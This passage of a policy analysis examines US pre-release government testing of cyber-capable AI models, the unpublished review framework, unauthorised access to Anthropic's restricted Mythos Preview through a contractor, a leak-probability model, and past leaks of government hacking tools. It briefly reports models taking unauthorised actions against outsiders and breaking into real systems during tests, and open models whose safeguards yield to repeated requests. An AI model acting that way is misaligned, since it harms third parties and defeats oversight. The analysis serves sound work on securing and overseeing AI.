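Delaying a closed model's release can also shorten the lag before a comparable open model comes out, leaving defenders outside the programme less time to prepare. If a review holds back the closed model for a month and the open developers keep to their own timetable, these defenders have three to six months to prepare with it instead of four to seven. They would lose no time if the open developers needed the closed model's answers to train their own, since the delay would then hold up both models. A government that wants to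 give defenders more time should therefore end a review early when it finds little, or give more defenders access while it continues.

### Why a government should do the testing

Only a government can authorise an attack on its own classified systems, and Mythos found flaws in classified American systems during such a test. Intelligence agencies may also know where foreign hackers get stuck, and so whether a new model would help them get further. This is plausible but hard to check, because the threshold the NSA's director applies is classified. The NCSC's help with Zero Energy is a clearer example.

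But much of the testing needs no secret knowledge. The security company Irregular also tested Kimi K3, and reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that it was more reliable than earlier open models but had no verified solutions on the company's hardest set of tasks. The joint British and American test ranked the model similarly, above GLM-5.2 and below the leading closed models. GAO also warns that the US government as a whole isn't keeping pace with cybersecurity threats. The government's knowledge is therefore a strong reason for it to run a short classified test, but a weak reason for it to run the routine exercises, which a competent private laboratory could handle.

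The developer's conflict of interest is a better reason for outside testing, although it doesn't show that governments must do it. Companies may exaggerate an ability to attract attention or play down a risk to protect a launch date. Even without dishonesty, a developer's headline figure can differ greatly from an outsider's, as Claude's severity ratings did from the maintainers'. Private evaluators can correct such errors, but they depend on developers for early access and may hesitate to offend them. Government testers also depend on developers' goodwill while the agreements remain voluntary, and an agency that wants to use a model in its own operations has a conflict of interest too. Using several testers with different interests is probably safer than relying on one.

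### Testing after release

Testing a model after its release would avoid most of these risks, because the testers would need only the access that every customer has. It can also be quick. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the British and American institutes published their assessment a week later, shortly before the company was due to publish the weights.

The institutes' quick evaluation was limited. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their tests, and they based their estimate of its overall ability on a single benchmark. GAO took far longer with its covert chatbot tests, which it ran in spring 2026 but did not publish results from until 18 November, according to MeriTalk. Those tests concerned explosives and the electrical grid rather than hacking, but they show that a careful official process can take months while the product stays on sale.

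Safeguards also limit what testers can do from an ordinary account. A developer could give them a version with reduced safeguards after release, but by then attackers would have had the public version for as long as the testers. If the weights had been published, an alarming result would also come too late to recall them. Tests after release are still worth running because they cover the version customers receive and any jailbreaks found since release.

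### Developers who do not take part

A voluntary review does not constrain a developer that declines it, and the models outside the American programme have weak safeguards. In the joint test, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but usually complied when AISI asked again. Cost is not a major obstacle either. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

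Compulsory testing would close part of the gap. In May 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the Trump administration to screen new models for hacking and weapons abilities and to deny government contracts to companies that failed, CNA reported. The rule would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI products. The threat of losing contracts would put pressure on large American suppliers, but not on a Chinese laboratory that gives its weights away and has no American government contracts.

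The National Academies conclude that limits on access may slow the spread of the strongest offensive abilities but are unlikely to be comprehensive or durable, and that long-term security will depend more on resilience. Vetting can contribute to resilience even though it can't stop an outside developer. Testing today's best closed model gives governments a rough forecast of what anyone may be able to download some months later. The forecast is useful only if officials tell the people who run hospitals, banks and water systems what to expect, which they can do without revealing how to carry out attacks.

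## How the American review process handles an unreleased model

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, federal agencies test the AI models that are best at hacking before other outside organisations get them. The agencies also help hospitals, banks and utilities obtain the same models. These two roles conflict, because protecting hospitals means giving a model to many more people than the few who should have it during secret testing.

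The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), fills only three pages in the Federal Register and leaves nearly all the detailed protections to a separate framework. Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline but have refused to publish it, so outsiders can't check the rules that should stop a government tester from leaking a model.

Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. According to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, the draft would have given the government up to 90 days with each model, while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows 30 days.

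### From benchmark to release

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for cyber ability and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was good at biology but poor at attacking computers would fall below it.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions and the threshold secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and avoid review, and a foreign intelligence service that knew the threshold would learn what American officials consider dangerous. But the secrecy also means that a developer can't work out for itself whether its model is covered. It has to ask, and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate".

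The NSA's director decides whether a model exceeds the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. None of them has a veto, and the order provides no appeal. PBS reported that Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute, welcomed the order overall but worried about how vague this decision was.

The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days. This period ends when the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", although news reports often describe it as the 30 days before release. If a developer wants its partners to start work on 1 March, the government could have the model from 30 January. If public release follows six weeks after the partners start, it comes in mid-April, about ten weeks after the government gets access. The order sets no limit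 on the length of the partners' stage, which is when most defenders would get their head start. It also leaves open whether the developer gives the testers a login or a copy of the weights.

The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order contains no criteria for choosing them and no procedure for settling a disagreement.

Section 3 ends by prohibiting its use to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer may lawfully release a model without showing it to anyone. The prohibition applies only to section 3, and the government has other powers. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export-control office gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The office first allowed an undisclosed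 set of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit its new models to vetted partners.

This account comes from Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), which a nonprofit filed in a lawsuit against the administration. The nonprofit therefore has an interest in making the government look overbearing. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend a model. After June, a developer could reasonably expect trouble if it declined a voluntary review.

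### The protection clause

The government's access is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". Each term corresponds to a different way of losing or abusing a model:

- Confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements restrict what testers may tell others, including about the results.
- Cybersecurity requirements protect the computers on which the model or the test records are kept.
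- Insider-risk requirements deal with people who have a valid login, whom ordinary security measures let in.
- Intellectual-property protection covers the developer's trade secrets, such as the weights and the training methods.
- Limits on use determine what officials may do with the model besides testing it, which matters because the NSA also conducts espionage.

The list is sensible, and its drafters evidently considered government insiders as well as foreign hackers. But the word "appropriate" leaves the substance of every item to the framework. The order does not require background checks, limit the number of testers, or require agencies to delete copies or cancel logins after 30 days.

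It also contains no penalties for a tester who breaks the rules, no outside audits and no duty to tell the developer about a breach. The last omission is probably the most serious. A developer that learns of a stolen login can cancel it within minutes, but an agency embarrassed by the theft may prefer to investigate quietly first. If someone has already copied the weights, a prompt warning would at least give defenders time to prepare.

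Other laws partly make up for this. Under the Trade Secrets Act, for example, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authority can be fired and imprisoned for up to a year. Section 4 of the order directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which could include a rogue analyst, but not one who only passed the model to someone else. Under section 5, nobody can enforce the order against the government in court, so a developer whose model leaked would have to sue under a contract or another law.

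### Who can hold access

The number of organisations with access grows at each stage:

| Stage | Who may have access | Protections required by the order |
|---|---|---|
| Development and designation | The developer, and any officials it lets test the model | None specified |
| Government review, up to 30 days | Federal agencies, which the order does not name | The protection clause |
| Early access | Partners chosen by the developer and the government | None specified |
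| Help for defenders | Federal agencies, state and local authorities, operators of critical infrastructure | None specified |
| General release | Customers, usually with safeguards | None specified |

The protection clause applies only to the government's own access. Developers can write similar terms into their contracts with partners, and presumably do, but the order doesn't require them to. This is a strange omission, since the outsiders who used Mythos Preview got in through a company's contractor.

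To help defenders, section 2 of the order gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that, among other things, make security tools easier to obtain. These tools may include covered models "where appropriate", and the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those who should benefit. These organizations often have old software and few security staff, so they have much to gain from a model that can find flaws in their systems. For the same reasons, they would struggle to protect a login to it. CISA could reduce the danger by having a specialist run the model for a hospital and hand over only the list of repairs, which the order permits but does not require.

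Findings also spread through a clearinghouse that Section 2 created to check reported software flaws and distribute patches. The administration launched it in July under the name GOLD EAGLE. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive model details and cyber threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target.

### The August framework

The framework should turn the protection clause into working rules and identify the trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. On 4 August officials discussed the final version at the White House with those companies and others, including Meta and Nvidia.

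Public information about the framework comes mainly from unnamed people. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) is the fullest account. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national-security risk, although a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either term. Officials from several agencies conduct the review. They want a version as close as possible to the one the company will launch, which reduces the risk that the public gets a different checkpoint from the one tested.

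Models under review reportedly stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs. Axios, as quoted by Nolan, reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean the developer's employees, who might then have to stop using their own model during the review. If it means government employees, the limit is an ordinary precaution against insiders. The first reading would be much more disruptive for the developer, but only the text could show which reading is correct.

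Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Chinese developers probably would not have volunteered, but the exclusion also leaves out American companies that publish their weights. Nolan found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. An early check would be most valuable for these releases because they cannot be undone.

The order makes the benchmark and threshold secret but does not classify the framework, which many observers had expected to read. A White House official told Axios that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House also argued that national-security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. That is a good reason to redact some passages, but not to withhold the definition of a trusted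 partner.

As of 10 September, the White House hadn't indicated when it might publish the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results, or even say whether a company took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model only because Sam Altman chose to say so. He called the process "productive".

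### Attempts to obtain the text

Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, says the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. The order does not give officials that power, though what happened to Anthropic in June makes the complaint easier to understand.

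The White House science office soon released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. They revealed little more than that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

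The White House's refusal, dated 30 October, lists the records it is withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list, which covers 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is the framework itself, which is dated 31 July and runs to seven pages. That is short for a document that has to define the covered models, set security rules for several agencies and explain how to choose partners, so much of the detail may be in other documents or may not have been written down.

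The government cited national security as one ground for withholding the framework. That exemption covers only properly classified information, so citing it seems inconsistent with the White House official's remark in August. Perhaps only some passages are classified, or somebody classified the document later. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

Another 28 of the records are messages telling AI developers which trusted partners officials had cleared for early access to a covered model. The government said it derived the names from confidential customer lists, so developers probably propose their own customers and officials approve them. The earliest message is from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were deciding who could use restricted models before they had finished the rules for doing so.

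### Whether secrecy helps

A Semafor columnist defended the administration, writing that "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He agreed that secret tests inspire little confidence and that nobody would accept them for drugs or cars. But he compared AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of accidents, research and regulation. No agency can yet certify a model as safe. He argued that the review mainly gives the government an early look at upcoming models. In his view, this may help it with cyberattack and defence, and the government would want to keep it private anyway.

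He is probably right that the tests cannot certify safety, and critics who compare the framework to a drug approval expect too much of it. His argument is weaker as a defence of secrecy, because if the framework contains little, publishing it would reveal little. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the government's later claim that disclosure could cause grave damage to national security.

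On 9 September, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, they accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts. But they argued that rules known only to the largest companies would put smaller developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needed to see the framework before writing its own laws.

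Secrecy also invites suspicion whatever officials decide. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* points out that people may attribute an approval to political favours and wonder why officials refused a model.

To prevent leaks, agencies should keep test questions and exploits secret. They should probably also keep the names of trusted partners secret, because a public list would show hackers which companies have logins worth stealing. Publishing the criteria for becoming a partner and the rules on logging, audits and breach notices would reveal little to an attacker who doesn't know how an agency has set up its systems. It would also let security experts point out gaps before a thief found them. Insiders may also behave better if they know that someone outside the agency checks the logs.

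### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

The NSA's director helps to set the threshold and decides which models exceed it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published on 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists objects that no outsider can catch a mistake. It wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to check the tests. These centres work under long-term government contracts, already have secure buildings and do not depend on money from AI developers. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision.

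The centres would be independent of the developers but not of the government, since several already work for the agencies whose tests they would check. They might well catch a technical error, but they would find it harder to tell the government, their main customer, that it had misused a model. Using outside assessors would also give more people access to the model. The government could limit the added risk by letting them check the method and the records without using the model, at least in routine cases.

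The federation also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. This is cheaper and creates almost no new danger. A water company could find out whether it qualified, and a competitor could see whether officials were favouring certain companies. The criteria would do more to prevent leaks if they also covered how well an applicant protects its logins and supervises its contractors.

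### Making the review compulsory

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants more than publication, and in May it asked for compulsory screening. The September letter does not include this demand, probably because some signatories would have refused to sign. One signatory was the R Street Institute, whose fellow Adam Thierer had already called the voluntary framework a "de facto licensing regime", as Nolan reported.

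Some members of Congress also want firmer rules. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of advanced models under a civilian-led framework. Lori Trahan, one of its House sponsors, said the work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The Congressional Research Service lists another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, among proposals to require evaluation of certain models before deployment. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve these bills' prospects, though Trump could still veto them.

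Compulsory review would give government agencies access to more unreleased models, and a developer that distrusted an agency's security could no longer protect its model by refusing. Congress would therefore have to decide how agencies must protect the models before making review compulsory. It could also add penalties, audits and a duty to report breaches while keeping review voluntary. That seems the better place to start, because these rules would protect the models that agencies already test.

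A law would also be more stable than the present arrangement, which the White House can rewrite. In November, Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, replaced Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director who had implemented the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. If she changed the framework, people outside the government and the participating companies might not know.

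### The British comparison

Britain's arrangement is also voluntary. The main difference is that UK AISI still publishes its results. In August, Congress began asking why the American centre had stopped publishing its own, the Associated Press reported.

Nolan reported that the British institute disclosed how many unauthorised actions each model had taken against outsiders in its July tests, 19 in all, and explained that it had deliberately connected the models to the internet. If a model took such actions during an American review, the order would not require officials to tell the public, the developer or the people affected.

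## How outsiders obtained a restricted model through a contractor

Outsiders reportedly used a contractor's access to get into Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, eight weeks before Trump signed the executive order. The order leaves access through contractors unprotected.

### An accidental announcement

Mythos became public knowledge before Anthropic intended because of a mistake with its website. The software behind the company's blog made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private. Nolan reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (2026) that close to 3,000 unpublished files were open, without a login, to anyone who knew how to request them. Fortune told Anthropic about the exposed files on 26 March, and the company then closed them off.

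Many of the files were discarded images and logos, but one was a draft blog post about a model called Claude Mythos. The draft described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*) and set out the plan to let defenders use it first. Anthropic blamed human error and said the files did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems or customer data. It confirmed that a small group of customers was already testing the model. Within days, the company also accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*).

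The March files gave people who hunt for unreleased models twelve days' notice that Mythos was worth finding, but they did not give anyone a way to use it.

### The launch and the Discord group

On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. It named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and said that over 40 other organisations had access. News reports usually put the total at about 40, but Anthropic later counted roughly 50 initial partners. None of these figures measures how many people could use the model, since some partners may have given logins to far more engineers than others.

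The outsiders belonged to a private group on Discord, a chat service, that collects information about unreleased AI models. They used the access of a member who worked for the contractor and guessed the model's online location from what they knew about Anthropic's habits. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some of that knowledge came from an earlier data leak at Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models.

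The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) describes the group as exploiting a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of a vendor. The group therefore didn't have to defeat Anthropic's own defences. Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully, but a contractor's employee could reach the model without being on the list of partners.

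Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the chat group had Mythos before the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects American infrastructure. The restriction had therefore kept the model from CISA, at least for a time, but had not stopped the group from getting it.

### What Anthropic confirmed

Bloomberg first reported the story on 21 April, two weeks after the launch. Bloomberg's source asked not to be named for fear of reprisal and supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Most later articles repeat Bloomberg's account, so they add little evidence.

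Anthropic confirmed less than many headlines suggested. A spokesperson told Agence France-Presse that the company was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. This statement doesn't confirm that the access took place. The live demonstration makes the access very likely, but much of the rest of the account depends on the source's word.

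| Claim | Who made it | Anthropic's public response |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders had used Mythos Preview since 7 April | Bloomberg's source, with screenshots and a demonstration | It was investigating |
| They got in through a contractor | Bloomberg's source | It was investigating a report about a vendor's environment |
| They built simple websites and attacked nobody | Bloomberg's source | Its statement did not address this |
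| They could also use other unreleased Anthropic models | Bloomberg's source | Its statement did not address this |
| The access did not spread beyond the vendor's environment | Nobody outside the company | It had no evidence of any spread |

The claim about other models comes from The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. If it is true, the weakness had little to do with Mythos, and tighter rules for Glasswing partners would not have removed it. Anthropic's finding that the breach had not spread was also preliminary, since the company made that statement when the story was first reported.

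The investigation was still open on 22 April, and it was unclear which vendor was involved (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome, though it has been more forthcoming about other incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), dated 31 August, opens with an account of models that got into real computer systems during tests. Without a similar account of the April case, the public can't tell when the company cut off the group's access, how many people had used the model or what they kept.

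### Use of the model, but not the model itself

No report says that anyone copied the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access, but it could not recover anything the model had already written for them. According to The Next Web, Anthropic engineers without formal security training had asked Mythos to look overnight for flaws that would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, and they had working exploits by morning. The outsiders had access for at least fourteen nights. They may also have faced fewer safeguards than an ordinary customer would. Anthropic said in June that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough to release a model this capable to everyone, so Mythos Preview presumably relied heavily on limiting who could use it.

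The group's reported use of the model to build websites offers little reassurance. According to Tom's Hardware, the group avoided requests about hacking to escape detection, which suggests caution more than good intentions. The person who described the use as harmless also seems to have been the contractor's employee, who had reason to play it down. Even if the account is accurate, it covers only what the group had done by 21 April. A member could later have decided to misuse the model, or sold access to someone who planned to.

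Anthropic's logs could probably settle the question, which is a good reason to publish the outcome.

### The inference about China

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a "random Discord online forum" could get in, the model has "already been breached by China".

Lindner offered no evidence of a Chinese breach. He reasons that a capable intelligence service can do whatever hobbyists can do, which is plausible but shows only that China might have gained access. He also overlooks that the hobbyists succeeded partly by luck, because one of them already worked for the right contractor. A foreign service would have had to recruit or deceive such a person.

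China's hackers have a motive for theft. Before the Mythos launch, Nolan reported, Anthropic had caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code in a campaign against roughly 30 organisations. But that campaign used a product already on sale. Governments should treat Lindner's statement as a warning that a quiet theft is possible, and plan for one without assuming it has happened.

### A simple model of leaks

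Lindner made a stronger point when he said that a leak becomes more likely as more people get access. He estimated that thousands of people at the Glasswing companies could probably use Mythos.

Suppose that *n* people can use a model and that each has the same probability *p* of leaking it during some period, whether on purpose or by accident. Suppose also that one person's leak has no bearing on anyone else's. The probability that a given person doesn't leak is 1 − p, so the probability that nobody does is (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one leak is then

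P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each person is very trustworthy, with an illustrative 0.1% probability (*p*) of failing, the probability that at least one person fails is about 4.9% with 50 people and about 95% with 3,000. The table also shows the results for values of *p* ten times higher and lower.

| Chance per person | 50 people | 500 people | 550 people | 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 25.9% |
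| 0.1% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 42.3% | 95.0% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 99.3% | 99.6% | Almost 100% |

Nobody knows the value of *p*, and the Mythos case hardly narrows it down. If one person in 3,000 leaked (the 3,000 is a guess), the exact 95% confidence interval for *p* runs from about 0.001% to 0.19%.

A 0.1% chance of each person leaking may be too high an estimate. About 200 organisations, including the US government, had Mythos Preview by June, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*. If each had 60 users, the same ratio as 3,000 people at 50 organisations, then 12,000 people had access, and that rate would produce about a dozen leaks on average. Far fewer are publicly known, so either people are more reliable than the illustration assumes or most leaks stay hidden.

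### What government analysts add

To find the risk that government testers add, suppose that 500 people at the developer and its partners already have access and that 50 analysts join them. At 0.1% each, the probability of at least one leak rises from about 39.4% to 42.3%, or by three percentage points. In general, adding *m* people to *n* existing holders raises it by

(1 − p)^n × [1 − (1 − p)^m].

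The first factor is the chance that no existing holder leaks the model, and the second is the chance that at least one newcomer does. The first factor shrinks as more people get access, so the same 50 analysts would add 4.9 percentage points to the chance of a leak if nobody else had the model, but only about 0.2 points if 3,000 people already had it.

The formula gives only the probability of at least one leak, so it leaves out the harm from any further leaks. If a Discord group gets a login and a foreign intelligence service later gets another, the second leak may do far more damage. The expected number of leaks is *n* times *p*, so 50 analysts add 0.05 to it however many other people have access. An official who used the formula to argue that vetting adds almost no risk once a model has thousands of users would be overlooking these additional leaks.

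Under the American order, the government may have a covered model before any trusted partner does, and a leak at that stage would reach attackers before most defenders had started work. But the government's review lasts at most 30 days, while partners may keep their access for much longer. Suppose the risk of a leak is 0.1% per person per month. If 500 people at partners have the model for six months, that is 3,000 person-months, and 50 government analysts with access for one month add only 50 more. The analysts would raise the probability of a leak from 95.0% to 95.3%, but only if the agencies cancel their logins after 30 days.

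### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to leak, which is false. If the probabilities differ, the chance of no leak is the product of each person's chance of not leaking. One careless person with a 10% chance of leaking then adds as much risk as about 105 people with a 0.1% chance each. Removing that person would reduce the risk more than halving a team of 200 people who each have a 0.1% chance. This is roughly what went wrong with Mythos, since the leak depended on one contractor's employee and not on the average reliability of the staff at Apple or Google.

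Leaks aren't independent either, because people share login systems, storage and suppliers. One mistake can expose all of them at once, as a single website setting did in March. If the source was right about the other unreleased models, the April access is another example. An extra person in the same system therefore adds less risk than the formula implies, but an extra system adds more.

That distinction matters for government testing. Fifty analysts who connect to the developer's existing servers mainly add the risk of their own mistakes. If an agency instead sets up its own laboratory with a copy of the model, it also adds the risk of faults in the laboratory. If there is a 5% chance of a fault that exposes everything in the laboratory, the overall risk in the example rises from 39.4% to 45.2%, almost twice the increase from the analysts alone. Such a fault could also expose the model's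 weights.

Analysts may also be more valuable targets than the average partner, because they often work with reduced-safeguard versions and one office may hold models and findings from several competing developers. A foreign service would try harder to reach them. If that made each analyst five times as likely to leak as other holders, 50 analysts would raise the risk in the example by 13.4 points instead of three. But agencies also vet their staff and can keep a model on a network with no internet connection. If such precautions made each analyst one-fifth as likely to leak as other holders, the increase would be only 0.6 points.

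The answer therefore depends much more on how an agency works than on how many analysts it has. The formula is still useful for showing that a small team can be a large risk and for countering the idea that careful selection makes a list of thousands safe.

### How far the case applies to governments

The Mythos leak came from the private sector, so it is not evidence that government analysts leak models. UK AISI also tested Mythos Preview in April, and no public report has linked the institute to the leak.

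That clean record, however, is weak evidence that the institute is safe. If 50 British analysts had each had a 0.1% chance of leaking the model, there would have been a 95% chance of no leak. Even if each had had a 1% chance, which would be alarming, there would still have been about a 60% chance of no leak. The known cases are also a biased sample, because the Discord group showed a journalist what it had done, whereas a spy would have kept quiet.

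Outsiders could obtain a model from a government agency in the same way, because agencies also rely on contractors. UK AISI, for example, had outside help to build its hardest test. An agency that checks its own analysts thoroughly but lets a supplier run the computers would have the same weakness that the group found at Anthropic. The NSA would presumably be stricter than a start-up's vendor, but smaller bodies that borrow staff and machines are also involved in testing.

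The group had reportedly had access for two weeks, nearly half the length of a 30-day government review, and still had it when Bloomberg published its story. In that time, Anthropic had either not noticed the access or not managed to stop it.

The case is less useful as evidence of how long a model can stay secret, because Anthropic has been widening access anyway. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, provided they first met its security requirements, and predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such abilities. In October it opened its most capable models to security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access. As more people get a model lawfully, a stolen login to the same version becomes much less useful. A version with reduced safeguards in a government laboratory stays valuable for longer. Officials' record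 with their own hacking tools, some of which have leaked, is a better guide to how they might guard such a version.

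## What earlier leaks from governments and trusted partners show

The NSA, the CIA and a contractor that served Western governments have all lost hacking tools. Microsoft has also investigated whether a trusted partner leaked software flaws that it had learned about early from the company. None of these cases involved an AI model, but guarding hacking tools is much the same job as testing AI models in secret, which the NSA has also done.

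### The NSA's tools and WannaCry

An anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools that came from the NSA. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. According to bad.technology's *WannaCry Ransomware Shuts Down NHS Hospitals*, it later helped spread the WannaCry ransomware, which locked victims' files and demanded payment.

On 12 May 2017, WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office. The attack did not specifically target the National Health Service (NHS), but it disrupted over a third of the NHS trusts in England, which run hospitals and other services. The trusts cancelled thousands of appointments and operations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NHS and Government to Blame for WannaCry, Says NAO*.

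Computing's *NHS could have avoided WannaCry simply by patching Windows 7* reported that the patch had been available for two months and that the health service's technology body had sent urgent alerts about it in March and April. At the patching pace Verizon measured, about 38% of organisations still lack a patch after 60 days. An agency that loses an exploit therefore can't undo the loss by telling the software's maker, even if it does so at once.

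The NSA has not said publicly how the tools got out, who had access to them or when it noticed the leak. WannaCry is therefore good evidence of what a leaked government tool can do, but not much help in working out which precautions failed.

### The CIA's Vault 7

The CIA's loss is much better documented, because the agency's own review became evidence in a court case. US Senator Ron Wyden then obtained a redacted excerpt of the review from the Justice Department, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

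Joshua Schulte wrote software at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which breaks into foreign computers. The Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* describes how he stole its tools. In March 2016 his managers moved him after a quarrel with a colleague. He then used his administrator privileges to regain control of a project. His managers noticed, warned him and ordered his privileges removed. But he had already secretly opened an administrator session, and on 20 April he used it to copy the centre's archives and delete hundreds of log files. He sent the archives to WikiLeaks, which began publishing parts of them in March 2017 as Vault 7.

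The managers had identified the right man and made the right decision, but they still lost the files. An agency that cancels an AI tester's password could make the same mistake if it doesn't also end the tester's open sessions.

The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) lists the wider failures. Nobody monitored users' activity on the network that held the tools. Users shared administrators' passwords, and most of the sensitive tools were open to people who didn't need them. The centre had no effective controls on removable drives and no plan for a leak. Yet the network was certified and met all the agency's requirements at the time. The American order on AI testing asks for "appropriate" protections, and a laboratory can likewise comply with the order and still be easy to steal from.

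The agency learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, more than ten months later. The task force wrote that "we might still be unaware of the loss" if a thief had taken the data for a hostile state. Even then, the agency could only estimate that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would occupy one terabyte, so an agency with equally poor records might not be able to tell whether a thief had taken the model.

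Keeping the finished versions of the tools in a better-protected folder apparently helped. The task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks didn't have them, and thought the folder's size, several terabytes, had also made it harder to copy. Prosecutors later said that Schulte had stolen the entire archives, which isn't fully consistent with the task force's account, though he may have taken files that he never passed on.

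The Justice Department said the leak cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars and put its staff at risk. The agency also shut down some intelligence operations, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*. The public can't check the dollar figure, and prosecutors had an interest in stressing the harm. At sentencing, Judge Jesse Furman said of the damage that he had "no doubt it was massive", although its full extent would probably never be known. A jury had convicted Schulte of the theft in 2022. Most of his 40-year sentence was for the leak, and the rest was for possessing images of child sexual abuse, Fortune (2024) reported.

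About two years after leaving the CIA, while in jail awaiting trial, he used smuggled phones to send a reporter classified information about the agency's network and the size of some of its teams. An AI tester who leaves will likewise remember which jailbreak worked, even after the agency revokes their access.

### The Trenchant case

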